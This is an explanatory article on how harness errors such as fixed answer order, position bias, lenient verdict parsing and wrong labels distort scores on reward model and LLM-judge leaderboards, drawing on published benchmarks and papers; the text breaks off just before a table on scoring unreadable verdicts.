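# Evaluation errors and irreproducible scores on reward model and judge leaderboards

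## What a reward model leaderboard measures and how a score is produced

A reward model scores or compares answers from other language models, and developers use the results to train those models or to choose among their outputs. A judge is a language model asked to grade or compare answers, whether or not it was trained to do so. Both stand in for human raters, who are slow and expensive. Researchers test reward models and judges on benchmarks of answers whose relative quality is already known, and public leaderboards rank them by how often they prefer the better answer. Some of the published scores are wrong, and outsiders can't recompute some of the others. The cause is often the harness, the code that formats the test items, runs the model, reads its output and computes the score.

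The best-known use of a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect pairs of answers that people have ranked, train a reward model to predict the ranking, and adjust a chat model so that its answers score highly. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists other uses. In rejection sampling, developers use the reward model to pick the best of many sampled answers for a training set. In best-of-N sampling, the chat model stays as it is, and the user gets the highest-scoring of N answers.

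A scalar reward model outputs one number per answer and writes no text. Developers usually make one by taking an existing language model and attaching a small output layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a score, a design that Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, describe as the dominant one. The training rule comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. If answers 1 and 2 get scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer answer 1 is

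exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Only the difference between the scores matters, so a 4.5 from one reward model means nothing next to a 4.5 from another.

A generative reward model writes out an assessment, and the harness has to extract a score or verdict from the text. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, would reserve the term "generative reward model" for cases where the verdicts are used in training, and call the general practice "LLM-as-a-judge". The distinction hardly matters for a harness, which has to parse the text either way.

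### What accuracy counts

Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model ranks the chosen answer (the one labelled better) above the rejected one. Random guessing gets 50%. Best-of-four accuracy uses prompts with one chosen and three rejected answers, and the model gets a point only if it ranks the chosen answer above all three, so guessing gets 25%. Scores on the two metrics aren't directly comparable. A model that wins 90% of pairwise comparisons would get about 73% on best-of-four if the three comparisons were independent (0.9 cubed).

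Accuracy also ignores how narrowly the chosen answer won and why it won. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that generative reward models and judges reach correct verdicts for incorrect reasons. A harness that works perfectly would still count those verdicts as successes.

### The benchmarks

RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues built mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, has 2,985 pairs in four sections: 358 of ordinary chat, 456 of harder chat with trick questions, 740 on safety and 1,431 on reasoning. Most of the reasoning pairs set correct code against buggy code. Most of the material comes from earlier datasets. The original score also included a fifth section, made up of older preference test sets, at half weight.

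RewardBench 2 switches to best-of-four and to mostly new prompts taken from real conversations with chatbots. It covers factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, focus (staying on the question) and ties. The ties section has its own scoring rule because its questions have several right answers ("Name a color of the rainbow"), and a good reward model should separate right answers from wrong ones more sharply than it separates right answers from each other. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and results in best-of-N sampling, though the link to results in reinforcement learning was much weaker.

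*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model's scores reflect substance rather than style. It presents each chosen and each rejected answer in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting) and compares every chosen version with every rejected version, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Normal" accuracy covers the three comparisons where the styles match, "easy" covers those where the chosen answer has the more elaborate style, and "hard" covers those where the rejected answer does. The three accuracies can differ widely. Miao and colleagues list one popular reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, at 89.0% on easy, 74.7% on normal and 46.6% on hard.

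*JudgeBench* tests only whether a judge prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and paired a right answer with a wrong one, which gave 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding. A second set of 270 pairs comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each judge sees each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong.

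That rule lowers the chance level to 25% for a judge that guesses at random each time, because it has to be right twice. A judge that always picks the first answer scores zero. Fifty percent is the right baseline for a judge that is consistent but can't tell which answer is better, such as one that always picks the longer answer. Tan and colleagues overlook this when they draw random guessing at 50% and describe nearly all the fine-tuned judges as significantly below it. Only one of those judges, PandaLM at 13.14%, scores below 25%. Scalar reward models score each answer separately, so their chance level on the same pairs is 50%, and a table that lists them with judges mixes scores that have different chance levels.

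The last of the five, Preference Proxy Evaluations, comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). One part is 16,038 pairs of answers on which users stated a preference in Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models. The other is 2,555 prompts with 32 sampled answers each, checked for correctness by code. The benchmark uses these answers to draw best-of-K curves, which plot how often the reward model picks a correct answer from K answers, for K from 1 to 32. A curve that rises and then falls shows that the reward model scores some of the extra wrong answers too highly. Frick and colleagues also trained chat models with several reward models and found that, among the top reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after training. Even a correctly computed accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how useful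 a reward model is for training.

### One pair through the harness

Liu and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong, in which the prompt is about Schrödinger's cat. The chosen answer says the cat illustrates quantum superposition. The rejected answer is identical except that it incorrectly says "entanglement".

The harness first loads the model, its tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model reads) and the test items. In Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, RewardBench's maintainers reported that many public reward models had more than one output, so it was unclear which number was the reward. They also warned that a common data-loading tool can add or drop test items. Some RewardBench entries are chat models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses no separate reward model. For these, the harness computes a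 reward from how much more probability the trained model assigns to an answer than a reference model does, so it must load both models. When Lambert and colleagues left out the reference model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct's score fell from 82.2% to 64.2%. With a similar but wrong reference model, accuracy fell to about chance.

A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so their order doesn't matter. A judge reads both answers in one prompt, and the harness decides which comes first. If the harness always puts the chosen answer in the same place, position bias affects the score, because a judge may prefer an answer for where it appears. Frick and colleagues randomize the positions, and Tan and colleagues run the judge on both orders.

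Formatting wraps the text in a chat template, which adds markers that show where the user's turn ends and the answer begins. A wrong template rarely causes a crash, but it produces a plausible score for a slightly different test. Truncation can cause the same problem. Interconnects described a reward model whose tokenizer cut off the end of long texts, including the end marker at which the model should predict its score. The change log on PyPI, where users download the *RewardBench* harness, lists a fix for another bug with end markers.

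For a judge, formatting includes the instructions, which can affect the score more than the choice of model. On the correctness pairs of Preference Proxy Evaluations, Claude 3.5 scored 68% with the Arena-Hard prompt, which has the judge write its own answer first, and 59% with a prompt from the AlpacaEval family. GPT-4o-mini with the Arena-Hard prompt scored higher than Claude 3.5 with the AlpacaEval one. Neither prompt is a mistake, but a leaderboard row that gives only the model's name omits the choice of prompt, which changed Claude 3.5's score by nine points.

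The reward model then scores each answer. URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct cat answer 4.48 and the false one 4.47. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap means a 50.25% preference for the correct answer, yet it counts as a full success when accuracy is calculated. Small numerical differences, such as those caused by batch size, can reverse a margin this narrow. Interconnects puts the unavoidable error from such sources at 1–3% on most results.

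A scalar reward model outputs a number, so reading its verdict is trivial. A judge outputs text, which the harness searches for a choice, and if it can't find one, the output counts as a parse failure. Sometimes a judge returns no text at all. Malik and colleagues note that providers' safety filters may have blocked some of their safety items. They also tested judges in two ways, asking them either to pick the best of four answers or to rate each one separately from 1 to 10, and published whichever score was higher. This favors judges, because scalar reward models had no second method.

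To compare the verdict with the label, a harness that shuffles the answers must record their order, or it will mark correct verdicts wrong. It also needs a rule for equal scores. On RewardBench the chosen answer must score strictly higher, so a tie counts as a loss. With ratings on RewardBench 2, a two-way tie earns half a point. Rounding the two cat scores to one decimal place would turn the success into a tie at 4.5.

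The score is an average of thousands of these outcomes, and it changes depending on whether every item or every category counts equally. Computing it also requires a fixed number of items, but the papers give inconsistent counts. RewardBench 2 lists 1,865 prompts in its table and 1,876 in its text, and RM-Bench lists 129 items for its chat section in one place and 183 in another.

The last step is publishing the score, where the error is a row that doesn't identify what it describes. A table in the RewardBench paper lists gemini-1.5-pro-0514 twice, at 88.1 and at 80.7, with no explanation. The lower row includes the older test sets and the higher one doesn't, but that accounts for only about 1.4 points. Most of the gap comes from the harder chat section, where the same model name has 80.6 in one row and 63.5 in the other. Publishers also choose which rows the public sees. The file history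 of allenai's *reward-bench*, the code behind the leaderboard page, contains a change with the message "hide preview models from leaderboard".

### Leaderboards that use judges

Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench rank chat models, although they look similar to reward model leaderboards. A judge grades each chat model's answers or compares them with another model's, and the ranking comes from the grades or win rates. These benchmarks use the judge's verdict instead of a label for which answer is better. Their names cause confusion because RewardBench uses answers from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench in its test pairs, and JudgeBench uses Arena-Hard's prompt.

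A harness error affects different scores in the two settings. If the code misreads one verdict in twenty on JudgeBench, the judge's own score falls. The same error on Arena-Hard changes the chat models' scores instead, perhaps favouring models whose answers happen to produce readable verdicts. Both kinds of leaderboard use the same sort of prompt and parser, so evidence from one about how errors arise also applies to the other, though the size of the effect may differ.

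### Wrong labels

A harness that works correctly can also mark a model wrong because the label is wrong. While building JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues found that the automatic checkers that came with their source datasets rejected some correct answers over minor formatting issues, which would have put those answers on the "incorrect" side of a pair. They had GPT-4o-mini recheck every answer and dropped those where the two checks disagreed. For the factuality section of RewardBench 2, a similar cross-check between two language models removed around 30% of the items.

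Such a label may well come from a parsing fault, the same kind that corrupts a judge's verdict. But once the label is in the dataset, every model is tested on the same bad item, and rerunning the test with flawless code reproduces the same wrong mark. A score can therefore be reproducible and still wrong. A harness error, by contrast, may affect some models and not others, and correcting the code or settings removes it.

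## When the correct answer always comes first

Answer order is a harness setting that makes no difference to a scalar reward model but can change the score of a judge with position bias by many points.

Suppose a judge picks the first answer regardless of content on a share *b* of pairs. On the rest, it compares the answers properly and is right on a share *a*, whatever the order. If the harness always puts the correct answer first, the judge gets all of the *b* pairs right. If the harness shuffles the answers, the judge gets about half of them right. Consistent accuracy counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders, so it counts none of these pairs as correct.

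| Order of the answers | Score | *b* = 0.3, *a* = 0.7 | Judge that always answers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer first | *b* + (1 − *b*)*a* | 79% | 100% |
| Random order | *b*/2 + (1 − *b*)*a* | 64% | 50% |
| Both orders required | (1 − *b*)*a* | 49% | 0% |

Compared with random order, the fixed order adds *b*/2 to the biased judge's score, which is 15 points here. It can also reverse a ranking. A judge with no position bias that is right on 75% of pairs scores 75% under all three rules. It beats the biased judge by 11 points under random order but loses by four when the correct answer always comes first. Always putting the correct answer last lowers the biased judge's score to 49%. Its scores under the two fixed orders differ by exactly *b*, so running both measures the bias.

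The formula for consistent accuracy assumes that the judge's other verdicts stay the same when the answers swap places. If the judge instead decides independently each time, with a 70% chance of being right, the score falls to (1 − *b*)*a*², or about 34%.

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) names accuracy and consistent accuracy as the usual metrics for pairwise judges. A reader who sees only the word "accuracy" can't tell which of the first two rows of the table applies.

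### The JudgeSense withdrawal

The best-documented case of a fixed order is an earlier version of a benchmark that Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang withdrew after review. *JudgeSense* (2026) presents their replacement and describes what was wrong with the old version.

JudgeSense tests whether a judge gives the same verdict when the same request is worded differently. The judge sees each item under two instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and the stability score is the share of items on which its verdicts match. A judge that gives the same wrong verdict both times still counts as stable. Two of the four tasks are pairwise, with the judge picking the more relevant of two passages or the better of two responses. In the other two, the judge decides whether a statement is true or rates a summary's coherence from 1 to 5.

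The withdrawn version had only 75 items, which were in the source code, although the paper described them as coming from existing benchmarks. The correct answer came first in every pairwise item. Most judges got a stability score of exactly 1.000 on these items, and a reviewer pointed out that almost every judge had answered A every time.

A perfect judge would produce that result, because A was always correct and it would answer A on every item under both wordings. A judge that ignored the texts and always answered A would produce the same result, so the data could not be used to tell the two apart.

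Swapping the order doesn't lower the stability score of the judge that always answers A, because its answer never changes, but its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The new version therefore shows every pairwise item in both orders and reports accuracy separately. Its main measure, which compares stability under rewording with stability when the same prompt runs twice, still uses only one "canonical" order per item. A judge with strong position bias can therefore look stable on that measure, and readers have to check the accuracy figures to notice the bias.

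The other serious fault was in a factuality template. Its question was whether a response contained factual errors, and its instructions were to answer NO if the response was accurate. In the other templates, YES meant "accurate". The harness compared the raw answers, so a judge that correctly answered YES under one wording and NO under the other appeared inconsistent.

This template made judges look less stable than they were, and by nearly the same amount for every judge tested. Bellibatlu and colleagues took that uniformity as evidence that the problem lay in the test, since real instability should vary from model to model. By the same reasoning, the row of perfect scores on the pairwise tasks is also evidence of a problem in the test. Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote code to translate the inverted answers into the common format, but the code is unused because the new version has no inverted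 templates.

They then rebuilt the benchmark with 880 items from four datasets with human labels, and introduced new errors of the same kind:

- The code rotated through pairs of templates while alternating between correct and incorrect answers. The two cycles ran in step, so the choice of templates gave away the answer.
- Some responses appeared in several preference pairs with contradictory labels. A judge that reasoned correctly and consistently would have been wrong on nearly half of the preference items.
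- Human raters had preferred the longer response in roughly 70% of comparisons, so the authors removed pairs until the longer response won exactly half the time. They chose which pairs to remove by the margin of the human vote, which made one half harder than the other. Raters were unanimous on 16% of one half and 54% of the other.
- In the relevance task, they picked wrong passages that shared many words with the query. This went too far, and a judge could do much better than chance by picking the passage with fewer shared words.

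The first three errors had passed every existing check. They were found by asking what a rule that ignores the text's meaning would score, and by looking for patterns in the files that predicted the answer. On the released version, always answering A gets 50% on both pairwise tasks. Always picking the longer text gets 48.2% on relevance and 50.8% on preference. Picking the passage that shares more words with the query gets 54.0%, with a confidence interval from 47.8% to 60.0%, so a small shortcut may remain.

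This case shows how easily a fixed order can make a meaningless result look perfect. It doesn't show how many points a typical judge gains from it, because Bellibatlu and colleagues discarded the old figures. Estimating that gain requires results from judges tested in both orders.

### How much order changes a score

In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on RewardAnything-8B-v1, a generative reward model that compares answers directly. They were puzzled that it did well on RM-Bench but scored only 62.6% on JudgeBench, which requires a correct verdict in both orders. When they scored each order separately, the model got 77.1% with the chosen answer first and 65.1% with the rejected answer first.

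On JudgeBench's 350 pairs, these percentages work out to 219 pairs right in both orders, 51 right only when the chosen answer came first, 9 right only when it came second, and 71 wrong in both. Some of the 60 contradictory results could be ordinary variation between runs, but random variation should produce about as many changes in each direction, not 51 in one and 9 in the other.

The order of the answers also changes the model's rank. Wang and colleagues list four scalar reward models on the same benchmark, with scores from 66.9% to 76.3%. RewardAnything would beat all four if the chosen answer always came first, but it loses to all four when it must pick the chosen answer in both orders. Averaging the two orders would give it 71.1% and rank it in the middle.

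The simple formula fits these results fairly well. The 12-point gap between the orders gives *b* = 0.12, and the formula predicts a consistent accuracy of 65.1%. The actual figure is 2.5 points lower because of the nine pairs where the model leaned towards the second answer.

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu et al., 2026) provides a similar comparison for RewardBench. Qwen3-4B scores 78.6% in the paper's main results and 69.7% when it has to be right in both orders. The interpretation of this 8.9-point drop depends on how the harness ordered the answers for the higher score. If the chosen answer always came first, the drop equals *b*, and the judge picked by position on about 9% of pairs. If the harness shuffled the answers, the drop is half of *b*, and the judge picked by position on about 18% of pairs.

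Liang and colleagues also trained two improved versions of this model, one with ordinary reinforcement learning on labelled data and one with their own method, which rewards consistent verdicts. Their ordinary RewardBench scores are almost the same, at 80.0% and 80.3%. When verdicts must be correct in both orders, the scores are 71.4% and 74.2%, so most of the new method's benefit on this benchmark does not show up in the ordinary score.

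Bellibatlu and colleagues provide a broader but less direct measure, the share of pairwise verdicts in which the judge answered A. Since the correct answer is A exactly half the time, an unbiased judge should normally be near 50%, and a judge that picks the first answer regardless of quality on a share *b* of pairs should be near 50% + *b*/2. The median across their 25 judges was 51.8% on relevance and 50.4% on preference, and the highest value was 60.0%, which corresponds to *b* = 0.2. So most of these judges had little overall preference for the first answer on these items, and a few had a substantial one. The lowest value, 4.5%, is unrelated to position and arose because the harness couldn't read 43% of that judge's outputs. The measure can also miss bias, because leaning towards the first answer on some items and the second on others cancels out.

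*CodeJudgeBench*, a 2026 benchmark for judging code, reports that all 26 judges it covers are sensitive to changes such as the order of the responses. Sensitivity to order can be widespread even when the average preference for one position is low, for the reason just given.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each on 29 tasks. He reports that the answer shown first won the majority on 72% of tasks with GPT-4o-mini and 59% with GPT-4.1-mini, but only the GPT-4o-mini result was statistically significant.

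However, the paper says the order was random across trials, and it uses the same counts of A and B to measure how often verdicts change. If A means whichever answer came first, a judge that consistently preferred one answer would pick A about half the time and seem to change its verdict constantly, yet the reported rate of change is only about 14%. If A means one particular answer, a majority for A may just mean the judge preferred that answer. Neither reading seems to make both measures work, so the 72% is at best suggestive.

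### Why one judge's correction doesn't fit another

A leaderboard cannot fix old correct-first scores by subtracting the same number of points from each, because position bias varies between judges. Subtracting 15 points, the correction for a judge with *b* = 0.3, would lower an unbiased judge's accurate score of 75% to 60%. The score of a judge that prefers the last answer should instead be raised, because the fixed order lowered it.

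The bias also changes with the test items. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study by Shi and colleagues that covered twelve judges and more than 100,000 evaluations. It found that position bias is a stable property of each model and is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. A value of *b* measured on easy pairs will therefore probably be too low for a benchmark like JudgeBench, where the same capable model writes both the right and wrong answers.

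There is similar evidence for reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five scalar reward models on questions that list the possible answers, in the form "The answer is either w, x, y, or z". It varied the correct option's position in the list and measured how often the reward model scored that option highest. A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so it has no information about which one the harness sent first, but its scores can depend on the order of options inside the question. Shuffling the chosen and rejected answers doesn't remove that dependence.

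All five models showed the bias. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, preferred the last option, and its accuracy on grade-school maths differed by 37.2 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or last. The other four preferred the first option. Three of them shared a developer and training pipeline but had different base models, and their gaps on the maths questions were 4.4, 7.5 and 24.3 points. The model with the 24.3-point gap had a gap of 1.8 points on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and none on a set of BigBench tasks. Neither its training method nor its result on another dataset would have predicted its bias on maths.

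Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from inside each model. They took the average difference between the model's internal states when the correct option was first and when it was last as the "position" direction, and removed that component before the model produced its score. A version for multiple-choice questions used four positions. It cut the standard deviation of DeBERTa's maths accuracy across positions from 27.7 points to 4.3. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the smallest of the four newer models, the standard deviation fell only from 17.2 to 16.0, and for another it rose slightly, from 7.6 to 7.7. With the options written out in a sentence, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's bias shrank on maths but grew on MMLU, from 3.3 to 5.5 points.

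These corrections worked unevenly even though they were fitted to each model separately, so I would not expect a single number taken from one judge to work better on another.

### Shuffling, averaging and requiring both orders

Shuffling the answers is the remedy that needs the fewest calls to the judge, at one per pair. Arize, a company that makes evaluation software, documents a version that derives the random seed from the input, so the same pair always appears in the same order. Editing an item may change that order. After the judge chooses "Candidate 1" or "Candidate 2", the code converts the choice back to the original labels.

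Shuffling removes the bias only on average. Among the fraction *b* of pairs where the judge picks by position, the correct answer may by chance come first more than half the time. For *n* pairs, this adds an error with a standard deviation of about ½√(*b*/*n*). With *b* = 0.3, that is half a point on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, 1.5 points on JudgeBench's 350, and more than four points on JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs. Fixing the seed makes every rerun repeat this error but doesn't reduce it. If all judges see the same order, and the correct answer happens to come first more often, only the judges that favour the first answer benefit.

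Running both orders and averaging the scores removes this source of error but doubles the number of calls. The new JudgeSense calculates accuracy this way. Averaging gives the judge half a point when it is right in only one order. But it also hides the bias. A judge that always answers A gets 50%, the same as one that guesses at random, and the judge with *b* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.7 gets the same score as an unbiased judge that is right 64% of the time. The harness already has a separate score for each order, so publishing both would reveal the difference without extra calls.

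Requiring a correct verdict in both orders also takes two calls. It penalizes position bias heavily, which makes sense if the user cares whether a verdict can be trusted. But the resulting score doesn't separate position bias from other kinds of unreliability. A judge with no position bias and an independent 70% chance of being right on each call would score 0.7², or 49%, the same as the biased judge in the table at the start of this section.

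The rule is also stricter for models that compare two answers than for models that rate each answer separately. In PrincipleBench, Wang and colleagues' test of 487 pairs on qualities such as clarity and relevance, models that compare answers must be right in both orders, while the others have no such requirement. Generative reward models score lower than scalar ones on PrincipleBench, and the rule may explain part of the gap for those that compare answers. It can't explain all of it, because Wang and colleagues' own generative model rates answers separately and still scores 83.8%, below the weakest scalar model at 87.5%.

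A fourth option is to rate each answer separately, so the harness doesn't have to put the answers in any order. This takes two calls per pair, and the judge can't compare the answers directly.

### What the benchmarks do

Tan and colleagues set the clearest rule for JudgeBench, which is to test the judge on each pair of answers in both orders. Papers that use the benchmark, including those by Liang and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, repeat this rule when they report their scores. Preference Proxy Evaluations randomizes the positions of the answers instead.

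RewardBench scores aren't necessarily calculated with JudgeBench's both-orders rule, as the two figures for Qwen3-4B show. Liang and colleagues report main results on five benchmarks but state this rule only for JudgeBench. A judge's scores on RewardBench and JudgeBench may therefore differ by several points because of the scoring rule alone, even if the questions are equally difficult.

Testing both orders takes more calls on RM-Bench because each prompt has nine comparisons. A pairwise judge needs nine calls per prompt, or eighteen to test both orders. A scalar reward model needs only six scores, one for each version of the two answers.

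RewardBench 2 has four answers per prompt, and a judge can either pick the best one or rate each answer separately. Picking the best is the default, according to the instructions that Allen AI publishes with the code. The ties section, where a prompt can have more than 20 answers, always uses separate ratings.

A fixed order would distort scores more when a judge compares four answers at once than when it compares two. A judge that picks the first answer because of its position on a share *b* of prompts would gain ¾*b* compared with random order, or 22.5 points at *b* = 0.3. Testing all 24 possible orders is impractical, but four calls are enough to put the chosen answer in each position once. Rating each answer separately removes the problem. Since Malik and colleagues published whichever method gave a judge the higher score, position bias could have affected only some of the judges' results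 in their table.

None of this shows that answer order made a published score on these four leaderboards wrong. The documented failure is the one in JudgeSense. The appendices to *RLBFF* correct another group's RM-Bench score, but that mistake was in the averaging, and they mention no answer-order errors.

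## When no verdict can be read from the output

Sometimes the harness cannot read a verdict from a judge's output, as happened with many outputs of one judge in the JudgeSense tests. The choice of how many points to give a missing verdict can change a score by 20 points.

### How an output ends without a verdict

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, describe most of the ways an output can lack a readable verdict. Before training their own process reward model, which checks each step of a solution and not just the final answer, they had existing reasoning models do the checking. These models write out long working before they answer. The researchers tested them on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions labelled with the first wrong step, if there is one. Each part has about 1,000 items.

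Many of the outputs contained no overall verdict that the code could extract. Some gave a decision in the wrong format. In others, the model solved the problem from scratch and never judged the solution it had been given, probably because it had been trained to solve problems. The rest ran out of tokens because the model either kept re-examining the same steps or got stuck repeating itself.

In one of the printed examples, QwQ-32B-Preview checks a solution about the function f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2). It works through the steps, then keeps repeating a sentence that begins "No! The problem says" and garbles the formula. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has to put "yes" or "no" in a box. It writes that step 6 is incorrect, but gets stuck in a loop and never boxes an answer. A person could work out the verdict from that text, but code that looks for a boxed word can't because there isn't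 one.

The output lengths fit this explanation. When the DeepSeek model judged correctly, it usually used fewer than 3,000 tokens. Its incorrect outputs came in all lengths, with a sharp spike between 7,000 and 8,000 tokens. Khalifa and colleagues cap their own verifier at 8,192 tokens, and if the same cap applied here, most outputs in the spike hit the limit.

They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 examples of good checking. In each example, the code could extract a decision for every step, the decisions matched the labels, and the text stayed within 4,096 tokens. The share of unreadable outputs fell for every model except QwQ-32B-Preview, where it rose slightly. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained more than 70 points on F1, the benchmark's 100-point accuracy measure. A thousand examples are unlikely to have taught it that much mathematics, so much of the gain probably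 came from learning to finish and to put the verdict where the code could find it.

Short outputs can be unreadable too. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight judges decide whether a response agreed with a reference answer, ten times per item and under three prompts. Of the 52,500 ratings, 5.8% were unreadable. The smallest judge, gemma-3-1b-it, failed on 23% of its ratings and accounted for more than half of the failures. Its outputs averaged 131 characters, compared with 738 to 3,324 for the other judges, so a higher token limit wouldn't have helped.

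One of the three prompts also asked for a difficulty rating from 1 to 5. Under that prompt, gemma-3-1b-it produced fewer than three readable ratings out of ten on 119 of the 250 items. No other combination of judge, prompt and test set lost more than 13 items this way.

### What a permissive parser finds

A strict parser accepts only the requested form, such as a letter in double square brackets. It rejects an output that ends with "Response B is better", even though the meaning is clear. Developers therefore add fallback rules, the loosest of which accept any matching letter or number in the text.

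Suppose a judge hits the token limit after writing "Assistant A gives the right formula, but Assistant B". A parser that takes the last A or B in the text records a verdict for B. A parser that takes the first capital A may read the article in "A good answer would mention the date" as a verdict for A. If the judge rates answers from 1 to 10, a parser can read "step 3" as a rating of 3. In each case, the harness logs a normal verdict, and the failure rate stays at zero.

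In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) found such a rule in their own harness. They were training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to find counterexamples to false mathematical claims, and tested whether it could still recognise true ones by showing it 347 true theorems under two prompts. If the output contained no answer in the expected form, the harness took the last "true" or "false" anywhere in the text as the verdict, even when the model had run out of tokens mid-argument.

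With that fallback, the untrained model scored 86% on the first prompt and 71% on the second. When Zouak and colleagues required an answer, it scored 27% and 36%. On the first prompt, roughly 200 of the 347 outputs had earned a point without containing an answer. The best trained model's score fell only from 69% to 65% on the first prompt and did not change on the second, because the model had learned to answer in the required form. The stricter parser therefore moved the untrained model from 17 points ahead of the best trained model to 38 points behind it on the first prompt.

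This was a true/false test of a maths model, not a judge benchmark. The effect was unusually large because every theorem was true, so a stray "true" always earned a point. On a benchmark where A and B are correct equally often, a stray letter would be right about half the time. But the parsing problem is the same, and the fallback still unfairly helps whichever model fails to finish most often.

A strict parser can make the opposite error and reject real answers. Zouak and colleagues checked for this on the second prompt by looking at every response their strict rule had recorded as having no verdict, and all were unfinished. They had also widened the list of accepted phrasings after reading the answers that a narrower pattern had missed.

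Stray letters can also look like position bias. Judges tend to discuss the first answer before the second, so a parser that takes the last letter will mostly read B from an output cut short during the discussion of the second answer. Each B scores zero if the harness always puts the correct answer first, and one point if it always puts the correct answer second. Running both orders would reveal a preference for B, but a reader would naturally blame the judge rather than the parser.

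### The gemini-2.5-pro failures

The highest failure rate for a leading model comes from a pilot experiment in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), a study of whether judges repeat their verdicts on reruns. Two judges, gemini-2.5-pro and claude-haiku-4-5, compared two models' answers to 80 prompts from Arena-Hard. Each judge saw every pair of answers ten times in each order, for a total of 1,600 calls per judge. It had to explain its choice and then write A, B or tie as ordinary text. About 24% of the Gemini outputs had no readable verdict, while the Claude judge had almost no failures.

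The limit was 4,096 tokens, including the model's internal reasoning. The verdict came last, so it was missing from any output that ran over the limit. An explanation for this prompt normally takes a few hundred tokens, so Ayyagari attributes the failures to repetition loops rather than long explanations. Two settings may have contributed. The temperature was zero, which makes the model choose the most likely next token every time and is known to encourage loops. The reasoning budget was 128 tokens, the lowest the model accepts. Ayyagari warns that this isn't the model's default configuration and expects a standard budget to remove the problem, but the pilot didn't try one.

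The same model did much better in *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), which tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, with five verdicts in each output. The parser recovered 100% of Gemini-2.5-Pro's verdicts. The 24% therefore applies to one configuration of the model, not to the model in general.

For the main study, Ayyagari switched to schema-enforced output, in which the serving software restricts the model's choice of tokens so that the text fits a fixed structure. Here the structure was an explanation field followed by a verdict field that could hold only A, B or tie. The Claude judges instead had to make a tool call with the same two fields. The Gemini failure rate fell from about 24% to about zero, and at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge on every benchmark. The harness would also abort a run if more than 1% of its outputs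 were unreadable.

It isn't obvious why this worked so well. A schema guarantees a well-formed verdict only if the model reaches the verdict field. A loop in the explanation field is still valid text, so the schema would let it run until it hit the token limit. Ayyagari acknowledges this and infers that the constraint also steers the model away from loops. That may be right, but the only evidence is that the failures disappeared. Comparing output lengths from the same prompts with and without the schema would show whether it does.

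Enforcing a format may also change the judge's verdicts. Ayyagari put the explanation before the verdict, which at least lets the judge reason first. A schema containing only the letter would save tokens and almost rule out truncation, but it would probably produce different verdicts.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) shows how much a judge's verdicts can change with its instructions. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts under eight sets of instructions. When the instructions asked for only the verdict label, the outcome differed from the default on 41.6% of prompts, 28 percentage points more than unchanged reruns would explain. Ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. The label-only instructions also dropped the requests to write a reference answer and look for errors, so the lack of written reasoning may not be the only cause. A stricter format had little to offer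 here, since 16,996 of the 17,000 calls across all setups returned a readable verdict.

Another way to avoid parsing is to read the verdict from the model's probabilities. Khalifa and colleagues let their own verifier write up to 8,192 tokens, append the question "Is the solution correct?", and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. This always yields a score, even if the model was halfway through a loop, and the score doesn't show whether the model finished its check.

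Wang and colleagues use a similar method for their generative reward model in *RLBFF*. The reward is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". Their software returns only the 20 most likely tokens, so they set the reward to −50 if "Yes" or "No" isn't among them. Taken literally, this rule would also give −50 to an excellent answer if the model put so much probability on "Yes" that "No" fell out of the top 20. Wang and colleagues defend the rule partly as a penalty on extreme probabilities. The appendices to *RLBFF* don't mention looping outputs, so they don't help explain why several of the generative models did so badly on JudgeBench.

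### How many points a missing verdict gets

Suppose the harness can read a share *p* of a judge's outputs, and the judge is right on a share *a* of those. There are three common-sense ways to score the rest. With figures like those in the Gemini pilot for *p*, and an assumed accuracy of 85%, they give very different results:

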